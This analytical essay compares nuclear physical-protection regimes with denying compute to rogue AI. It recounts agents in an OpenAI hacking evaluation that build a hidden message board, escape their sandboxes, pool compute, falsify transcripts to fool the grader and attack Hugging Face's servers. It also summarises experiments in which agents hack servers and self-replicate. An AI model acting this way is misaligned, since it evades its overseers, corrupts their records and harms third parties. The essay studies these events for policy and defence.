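# Nuclear security against nonstate actors as an analogue for denying compute to rogue AI

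## Two nuclear regimes, and why the comparison with AI usually picks the wrong one

Peaceful nuclear material can end up in a bomb if the government that holds it uses it for weapons or if somebody steals it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies *safeguards*, which use accounting, inspection and monitoring to check that states are not using peaceful nuclear material for weapons. States maintain *nuclear security*, meaning measures to prevent, detect and respond to theft, sabotage, smuggling and other unauthorised acts involving nuclear material, chiefly by nonstate actors.

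Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from nuclear policy for more than a decade, nearly always from safeguards or from arms control between the superpowers. These comparisons fit the concern that governments will race to build dangerous systems. They fit much less well when an AI system acts without anyone's authorisation on computers that a company lawfully owns or rents. Nuclear security is a closer analogy for that case, because the owner is not the suspect.

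### Safeguards: the state as suspect

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Their terms come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). The state keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and IAEA inspectors check those accounts with their own measurements. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. *Diversion* means the removal of declared nuclear material from its stated peaceful use by the state that holds it, so the term doesn't cover theft by anyone else.

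The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might suffice for an explosive device, allowing for losses in manufacture. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that number, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

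Whether an alarm is timely depends on how long a state would need to turn each form of material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming everything else was ready. The glossary's estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An alarm within that time is useful because other governments can then put pressure on the state. It is much less useful against thieves. Terrorist groups are immune to political pressure, as *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* points out, and they may evade capture for a long time if they get away with the material.

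### Nuclear security: the state as guardian

The IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, the agency's top-level guidance since 2013, places responsibility for nuclear security entirely with the state. Governments pass the laws and license the operators, who are responsible for security at their own sites. The IAEA gives advice but does not guard facilities or material.

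The most visible part of nuclear security is *physical protection*, meaning the guards, barriers, sensors and response forces that defend material and facilities against thieves and saboteurs. *Sabotage* is deliberately causing harm with nuclear material or a facility without removing anything. An *insider* is someone with authorised access to a facility, material or system who could misuse it. Most of the adversaries are *nonstate actors*, which UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines as individuals or entities not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

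Because the two activities share equipment and vocabulary, even professionals mix them up. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, tried to pull them apart by asking who the adversary is and what he controls. (They write "domestic safeguards" for most of what now goes under nuclear security.)

| | Safeguards | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The state that signed the treaty | Thieves, spies, saboteurs and terrorists, with or without a disloyal insider |
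| Owner of the facility and the material | The adversary | The defender |
| Adversary's resources | Those of an entire nation | Usually modest |
| Site staff, guards and fences | May help the state to cheat | Help the defender |
| Secrecy | Limited, since the host can insist on understanding the monitoring equipment | Normal, and useful to the defender |

They complained that the IAEA had taken seals developed for American sites, made very minor changes, and used them in buildings that belong to the state under suspicion. A seal that works well enough among trusted parties may not work there. They also considered a case that doesn't fit neatly into either regime, in which insiders or outsiders take material without the knowledge or consent of the state under inspection. They thought this was a job for domestic protection, not treaty inspectors.

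### Compute, weights and rogue AI

*Compute* is computing capacity for training or running AI models, usually specialised chips in data centres. Training produces *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Many users don't own these chips and instead rent time on them from a *compute provider*, such as a cloud or data-centre operator.

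The usual case for controlling compute starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and weights are files that are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four consequences. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so others can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Anyone with access to the chips can count them. Finally, some steps in chip manufacturing depend on a single company, whereas the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

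The advantage of concentrated chip manufacturing may disappear before chips that can meter their own use are in wide use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports estimates that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Sastry and colleagues compare AI with uranium step by step. Ore becomes yellowcake and then enriched uranium, much as raw materials become chips, which are then used to train a model. They admit that the match is inexact. Uranium is the material being processed, whereas a chip does the processing, so the chip's counterpart is a centrifuge and a data centre's is an enrichment plant. Inspectors can find that uranium is missing by weighing it, but they cannot detect an unauthorised program by counting chips, because running it does not change the count. Chips are also not radioactive, so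 border detectors miss them, and many of the measurements that inspectors make on uranium and plutonium have no equivalent for chips.

A *rogue AI* is an AI system that pursues a course of action its operators did not authorise and would stop if they knew of it. A *rogue deployment* is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Either could run on stolen or smuggled chips, or on *legitimately held compute*, which its owner or renter has a lawful right to use, whatever the software on it is doing.

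In that last situation, the owner of the data centre would want to stop the program, and the government presumably would too. The defender would have the staff, the guards and the access logs to work with, as in nuclear security. If a government or a company runs a dangerous system on purpose, the owner becomes the suspect again and safeguards are the better model.

Even so, the analogy with nuclear security is loose. The IAEA's guidance defines a nuclear security threat as a "person or group of persons" with the motivation, intention and capability to commit an unauthorised act, and a program is neither. A rogue AI also doesn't have to take anything out of the building, so sabotage, which happens in place, is a closer match than theft. What the IAEA's glossary calls misuse is perhaps closer still, because it involves a lawful facility doing forbidden work. The glossary's example is a reactor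 under safeguards that makes undeclared plutonium from undeclared uranium. But the glossary treats misuse as something a state does, and the remedy is again inspection of the state.

### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. Some draw on the 1940s, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret and the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Others adapt deterrence theory to rivalry over AI. A large group concerns international institutions, most often the IAEA. Hatz cites ten works that discuss it as a model, though most of the analyses also stress its limits. The newest group covers domestic safety regulation, including reactor licensing and nuclear liability law.

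Judging by Hatz's descriptions, none of the 43 uses the physical protection of nuclear material, Resolution 1540 or the response to nuclear smuggling as its model. A few address related subjects. Ding's 2024 study of how the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals considers an AI counterpart to permissive action links, the cryptographic locks on nuclear weapons. Stein and colleagues include the cybersecurity of nuclear facilities in a comparison of public and private auditors. Ord describes how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security, a clear case of stolen information, but draws the lesson that nobody should delay AI safety research in the hope that secrecy will provide more time.

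Part of the gap may come from the search. The keywords that Hatz gives as examples include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", but not nuclear security or physical protection, so the search could have missed papers about guards and insiders, though probably not many. Ansari's paper, from the following year, has the same leaning. It sorts adversaries into commercial actors, nonstate actors and nation-states, all of them people or organisations, and recommends that governance hardware meet a standard of tamper evidence like that of IAEA verification. Johnston and Maerli worried that tools designed for facilities with cooperative owners would be used in facilities with hostile ones. Much of the writing on AI has the reverse problem of planning for a hostile owner even where the owner would welcome help.

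Hatz also gives a reason to keep making imperfect comparisons. If a policy succeeded in the nuclear case but would fail for AI, it is useful to find out why.

### The objection to nuclear comparisons in general

Many people think the comparison is misguided. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that non-proliferation works as an export cartel, in which a few countries control an ingredient that nobody else can get and supply it on conditions. AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly brought advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale despite export controls, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of existing hardware. AI is also useful for almost everything, so controls broad enough to stop the harmful uses would restrict many harmless ones.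 Finally, one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no obvious threshold for controls to enforce.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that general-purpose AI models lack the technical boundary that separates peaceful nuclear programmes from military ones. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but the same AI ability that helps a chemist find a drug may help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

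The most damaging part of the objection is that AI models can be copied. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, concede that the release of model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Information about bomb design has often not been enough to build a bomb, but published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the training run, the stage that needed large numbers of chips. Publication is also irreversible, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses. Weights could also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

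Still, copies of a rogue AI's weights do nothing without compute to run them. Klyman and Piliero, though sceptical, observe that deploying an advanced model takes advanced chips, just as training one does. But running a model takes much less compute than training it, so denying compute to a rogue AI requires monitoring far smaller holdings, and far more of them.

Much of the remaining objection in AI Frontiers concerns attempts to keep AI from countries and companies that want it. Nuclear security instead lets licensed holders such as hospitals, laboratories and power stations keep using radioactive material, and aims to prevent its misuse. AI's general usefulness does not undermine such an arrangement. Neither does the concentration of compute in the United States and China, which control more than two-thirds of the world's total by Klyman and Piliero's figures. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon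 states, where the IAEA applies safeguards only to what the government offers for inspection, but they are as responsible as every other state for guarding material against thieves.

One remaining difficulty is that the value of AI increases gradually with compute, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is a definite amount to protect. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But that threshold measures training compute, and is little guide to how much compute a finished model would need to do harm.

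Compute providers can also run *know-your-customer checks*, which require sellers to verify customers' identities and report suspicious use. A respectable company whose software has begun to act on its own would pass the identity check. Guards and export licensing would not stop it either, because it is stealing nothing and its papers are in order. This leaves open which nuclear instruments, if any, still work when the holder of the compute is lawful and the software is the problem.

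## Whose compute a rogue AI runs on

Theft and sabotage call for different defences, so it matters whether a rogue AI has stolen the compute it runs on. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* separates two situations. In a rogue external deployment, the weights have left the developer's data centre and the model runs on hardware that the developer does not control. In a rogue internal deployment, the model stays where it was. For denying compute, it helps to divide the cases further by who holds the machines. An *agent*, meaning a model connected to software that lets it act, can run in four places:

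- on the machines of the company that developed the model;
- under the account of a customer, or of an organisation that deploys the model in its own work;
- on capacity that the agent rents with money it controls;
- on machines that the agent has broken into.

A rogue AI steals compute only when it breaks into someone else's machines. An agent running on its developer's machines or a customer's account may drop its assigned task for something else, but the developer or customer gave it the machine time. An agent that rents its own compute has paid for it, although the money may be stolen.

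Whether the machines are rented or hijacked, an agent needs a copy of its weights on them, and that copy is stolen unless the developer published the weights.

| Where the model runs | Lawful user of the machines | Theft of compute | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | The developer | No | No |
| Customer's account | The customer | No | No |
| Capacity the agent rents | The account holder, at least on paper | No, if the money is honest | Yes, unless the weights are public |
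| Machines it has broken into | Their owner | Yes | Yes, unless the weights are public |

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) instead classifies this activity by what the agent does. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, and breaking out means getting past the developer's containment. Both had happened by the time of writing in October 2026, while full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. An agent's category in one classification doesn't determine its category in the other, because it can break out of its test environment and into another company's servers while the model itself stays on its developer's machines. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *But have the weights left the server* makes the related point that an agent might gain lasting control of outside systems without moving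 its weights, so knowing where the weights are may not be enough.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of a rogue AI on its developer's own machines is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. It could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

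Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on tasks like these rarely gave up, and many began looking for ways to cheat.

There had been warnings since May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. An agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The agents used credentials that OpenAI had given them, so this took no hacking. Later in May, some agents also found a way onto the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy traffic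 from the agents knocked the package store offline on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

By the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new board and reached the internet again, using previously unknown flaws in the package store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the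 public.

The agents attacked Hugging Face only to learn more about the test's grader. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the grader would also check how they had got each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

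On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 server processes that handle datasets, and went from a single foothold to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

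The agents were fairly well organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test but would give the other agents useful information. The agents also got in each other's way, and a few refused to take part. One of those wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't" in its reasoning.

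The models ran on OpenAI's compute throughout. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that, if all else had failed, somebody could have walked up to the machines and cut the power. The agents didn't need extra chips, because each had an allowance of computing time for its own test and the message board let them combine those allowances. OpenAI describes the agents as pooling computing power across separate evaluations, which made them far more capable than any one agent alone.

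This is a problem for any scheme that watches for large concentrations of compute, because the dangerous amount was made up of many small, authorised pieces. A chip count would have shown nothing wrong, as it would with any unauthorised program, and an inspector reading OpenAI's list of running jobs would have found tests the company had approved.

The agents also stole compute by breaking into other people's machines. Besides Hugging Face's servers, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and relayed traffic through it. They also stored stolen credentials and attack tools in an account at another company. But none of these machines ran the model. If OpenAI had cut the power, the agents' access to them would have remained, but no model would have been running to use it.

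### Eleven days to an alert

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion, and OpenAI, as a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. It concerned different actions, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

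Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model. On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family still running. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last copy, even though it owned the machines, wanted the model off them and had the legal right to act.

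No one stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. It faded on 12 July because many agents' runs ended, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In July the company had such monitoring on much of its other work but not on these tests. Its estimate is plausible, but it comes from the company's own check after the event, when staff knew what to look for.

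### How much the outside inquiry could establish

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Their agreed scope also excluded how good the company's safeguards and response were, so OpenAI is the only source on those subjects.

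OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the inquiry's report, although the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting it, but they stand by their conclusions.

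The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and a copy of the message board. Three people could not read all of it in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read much of it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

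Agents had developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries falsified this way. The cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to fool the automated grader, not people. Still, a nuclear operator with a disloyal employee would at least hope for accurate access records, whereas these agents could alter part of the record of what they had done.

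The counts are probably sound. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that their data covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The account of what the agents were trying to do deserves less confidence because it depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Several specialists think "rogue" is the wrong word for these events. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said of OpenAI's agent in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thinks the agent cheated rather than ran amok. The expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blames careless engineers and warns against mistaking capability for intent. A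 commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to "going rogue" and "escape" as metaphors that may add to the problem they are supposed to explain. The practical worry behind these complaints is that a story about a rebellious machine draws attention away from the company whose carelessness allowed the incident.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended and does not imply malice. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* goes further and argues that describing the event as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point.

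Little in the record supports the claim that the agents did as they were told. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw and said that other approaches would fail. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds (one called it "arguably unauthorized") and then joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was spreading, and that over 90 per cent of them quickly took part. Woodward is right that the agents needed no goal of their own beyond passing a test. But if rogue AI means AI that does what its operators did not authorise and would have stopped, the case qualifies whether or not the agents were malicious.

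Legal responsibility may depend on intent. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins observed in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. That could leave a serious intrusion without an obvious culprit. Laws against theft from nuclear sites don't have this problem, because a person always commits the theft.

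### Agents on a customer's account

Most people who use AI agents did not develop the model. They pay for access, give the agent passwords and permissions, and let it work. An agent that misbehaves with this access has not stolen compute or weights, and it may not have had to break out of anything.

Examples began to appear that same summer. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models under test at the UK government's AI Security Institute directed harmful activity at real people and organisations. Among other things, they tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the AI Security Institute ran the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute had permitted the cyber testing in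 which one of the models, a Claude agent, manipulated people, but no one had authorised the manipulation. Furze's *Rogue AI* mentions a smaller case, from an Australian news report, in which a man's personal AI agent hacked his gym.

The stakes are higher when the customer is a government. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that agencies and contractors should treat the models they deploy as possible insider threats, because a model with access to classified information could do harm using only the permissions it already has.

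Responsibility is also less clear here than on a developer's own machines. The company that owns the computers may see a paying customer whose usage looks normal, while the customer may see only the agent's results. Either could stop the agent, but each may assume the other is watching it.

### Agents that pay their own rent

An agent could also rent computers in the ordinary way. Some researchers call a system that supports itself like this a self-sovereign agent. It would need an account, a means of payment and a model to run. Capable models are free to download and cheap to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental price of a single older data-centre chip, enough for a mid-sized model, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A larger model on two newer chips would cost $5 to $8 an hour.

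If such an agent earned its money honestly and ran on published weights, it would have stolen nothing, and the compute provider would be paid on time. The analogy with theft fails most completely in this case. If the agent ran on a private model's weights, the developer would have lost something, but the provider would still have no reason to complain.

### Machines the agent has broken into

Hijacking machines is much closer to what nuclear guards try to prevent, because an outsider gets into a facility and uses what belongs to somebody else. The main evidence on whether an AI could sustain itself on hijacked machines comes from work by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities.

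In their May 2026 experiment, they gave an agent a single set of instructions: break into a particular server, obtain the login details, and install a working copy of a model there along with the software that lets it act. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The team tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and several Qwen models, whose weights are public. An agent running on a private model had no access to its own weights, so it installed a copy of Qwen instead. The table's success rates exclude refusals, as the researchers' did.

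| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in less than a year. Leaving out refusals greatly raises the rate for GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 15 per cent of all its runs. The open models were copying their own weights, and the best of them had a success rate of 33 per cent on a single chip.

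Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In a separate trial, the researchers set up four machines with different cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started one agent on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied itself onto it and started the copy, which did the same to the third, and so on to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion, which is about how long OpenAI took in July.

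The targets were easy, however. Each had one simple flaw, lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real company would use, and stored its login details where a real server rarely would. The agent also knew which machine to attack. On the open internet it would have to find vulnerable servers that had suitable chips, and the researchers think this search is probably the main obstacle. The agents also copied themselves only because people told them to. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its own tests. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own.

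The Hugging Face attack weakens one of these reassurances. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's production servers without anyone directing them there, so the simplicity of test targets is no longer good evidence that real ones are safe. But the agents did not install a model on the servers they captured. Palisade's agents did copy a model, although their break-in was easier.

Chips would still constrain an agent that did combine them. It could run only on machines with enough memory for the model, which Air and colleagues say are a small but growing share of the servers on the internet. The owners of these machines would have some chance of noticing, since copying the larger Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes, and running it uses the chips heavily. But companies with such machines move and run large models every day, so the theft would look much like normal business.

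## The physical protection convention: keeping outsiders away from material

An AI agent that breaks into other people's machines is the closest counterpart to the intruder that nuclear guards prepare for. The treaty on keeping intruders away from nuclear material is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980 and entered into force in February 1987. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, the convention and its 2005 Amendment are the only legally binding international agreements on the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities used for peaceful purposes.

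### What the 1980 text requires

The protection duties in the original convention concern shipments. Each party must protect nuclear material in international transport on its territory, or on ships and aircraft under its jurisdiction. A party may not export material without assurances that the material will be protected to this standard on the way, and it needs the same assurances before importing from a country outside the convention. A country that hasn't joined therefore has to meet the standard if it wants to trade nuclear material with a party.

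The narrow scope was deliberate. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, the negotiating governments regarded protecting material within their borders as a domestic matter, unsuited to binding international standards. For protecting domestic sites, there were only the IAEA's recommendations, which governments could ignore. But the convention's criminal offences and its duty to help recover stolen material covered peaceful domestic material from the start. Article 2 of the 1980 text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2026), exempts domestic material only from the articles on transport, so NTI isn't quite right to describe the convention as not applying to domestic material at all.

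How much protection a shipment needs depends on the type of material and the amount. An annex sorts material that has not been in a reactor into three categories:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 10–20% | – | 10 kg or more | 1 kg to 10 kg |
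| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

While a shipment is in storage during transport, Category III material needs only an area with controlled access. Category II material also needs constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I, the guards must also be in close contact with a response force, and only people vetted for trustworthiness may enter. Category I starts at a quarter of the plutonium, or a fifth of the uranium-235, that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity under safeguards, so guards must be ready to stop thefts of far less material than the IAEA considers necessary for a bomb.

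The convention also obliges parties to criminalise acts including theft, robbery, embezzlement and fraudulent obtaining of nuclear material, threats to use it to hurt people, and unauthorised handling that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or substantially damage property. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the person or pass the case to its prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever".

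### What the 2005 Amendment added

NTI traces the amendment to fears of large-scale terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments adopted it in July 2005, but it needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties and did not enter into force until 8 May 2016.

The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) gives the full amended text. The duty to protect now covers nuclear facilities, and nuclear material for peaceful purposes in domestic use, storage and transport. Each party must guard against theft and sabotage, be able to find and recover missing material quickly, and limit the radiological consequences of any sabotage. The amendment also adds offences, including smuggling material across a border, attacking a nuclear facility or interfering with its operation, and directing others to commit a listed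 offence. A suspect can no longer avoid extradition by arguing that the crime was political.

The amendment also sets out twelve "fundamental principles", which parties must apply as far as is "reasonable and practicable":

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| A. State responsibility | The protection regime within a state is entirely that state's responsibility |
| B. International transport | A state stays responsible for a shipment until another state properly takes over |
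| C. Law and regulation | Licensing, inspection and effective sanctions |
| D. Competent authority | A regulator with adequate powers, money and staff, independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy |
| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers have the prime responsibility for carrying out protection |
| F. Security culture | All organisations involved give security due priority |
| G. Threat | Protection follows the state's current evaluation of the threat |
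| H. Graded approach | Requirements depend on the threat, the material's nature and attractiveness, and the possible consequences |
| I. Defence in depth | An adversary has to overcome several layers and methods of protection |
| J. Quality assurance | Programmes to give confidence that protection meets its requirements |
| K. Contingency plans | Licence holders and authorities prepare and exercise plans for theft and sabotage |
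| L. Confidentiality | Rules to protect information that could compromise security |

A government could apply most of this list to data centres with few changes, because little of it is specific to nuclear technology. Principle D would keep the ministry that tries to attract AI investment from also supervising AI security. Principle K might have given OpenAI's on-call staff a plan to follow when they received the security alert of 27 June 2026. Principle G would take more thought to apply, because the threat evaluation would have to include software that the licence holder runs on purpose.

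According to the IAEA, the convention had 165 parties by July 2025, and 138 of them had also joined the amendment. The other 27 have only the narrower duties of the original 1980 text. Neither text covers military material. The amended version excludes anything "used or retained for military purposes", along with the facilities that contain it, and leaves its protection to the state that owns it. A compute treaty with the same exclusion would not cover defence ministries' data centres, where a rogue AI could do some of the worst damage.

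The convention has no inspections to check whether parties comply, and NTI lists China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia among the parties that have opted out of its binding procedures for settling disputes. Case Lackner explains in *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* that the parties' review conferences assess whether the treaty is adequate, not how well each party carries it out. The 2022 conference agreed on a document that mentions new technology only in general terms and does not mention AI. Case Lackner wants the next conference, due in April 2027, to consider how nonstate actors could misuse AI and how states could use it to improve their security, both cases in which a person is in charge of the AI.

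### Whether the guards arrive in time

The convention requires protection but gives no way to measure whether a site's protection works. Engineers measure this with a calculation that goes back to *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), a Sandia Laboratories method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. The version here comes from *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter for the International Training Course.

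An intruder needs time to get through each barrier and complete his task, and each sensor along his route has some chance of detecting him. The guards need time to receive the alarm, decide whether it is real and reach him. An alarm is useful only if the intruder's remaining work will take longer than the guards' response. The last sensor on the route that leaves the guards enough time is called the *critical detection point*.

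The chance of *interruption*, meaning that enough guards arrive before the intruder finishes, is the chance that at least one of the alarms that count goes off. If those alarms have detection probabilities p₁ to pₖ, then

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

Arriving is not enough, because the guards also have to win. The chance that they do, once they have arrived in time, is the probability of *neutralisation*. The effectiveness of the system on that route is the product of the two:

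P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation).

Suppose a site's fence sensor detects an intruder 50 per cent of the time, its door sensor 80 per cent and its vault sensor 90 per cent. An intruder needs 9 more minutes to finish from the fence, 6 from the door and 2 from the vault. The guards win 80 per cent of the confrontations they reach in time.

| Guards' response time | Alarms that count | Interruption | Effectiveness |
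|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Fence and door | 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 7 minutes | Fence only | 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

If the guards take two minutes longer to arrive, the site loses almost half its effectiveness. The vault sensor is the best of the three but contributes nothing in either case, so replacing it with a perfect one would waste money. With the slower guards, a stronger vault door would help more. If it held the intruder for a little over a minute longer, an alarm from the door sensor would again leave the guards enough time, and the chance of interruption would return to 0.90. Adding the same delay outside the fence would not help, because nobody would yet know that an intruder was there.

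A real site has many routes, and the course scores the whole site by its weakest route. Guards generally have less time to stop sabotage than theft, because a saboteur only has to reach the target, while a thief also has to get out with the material.

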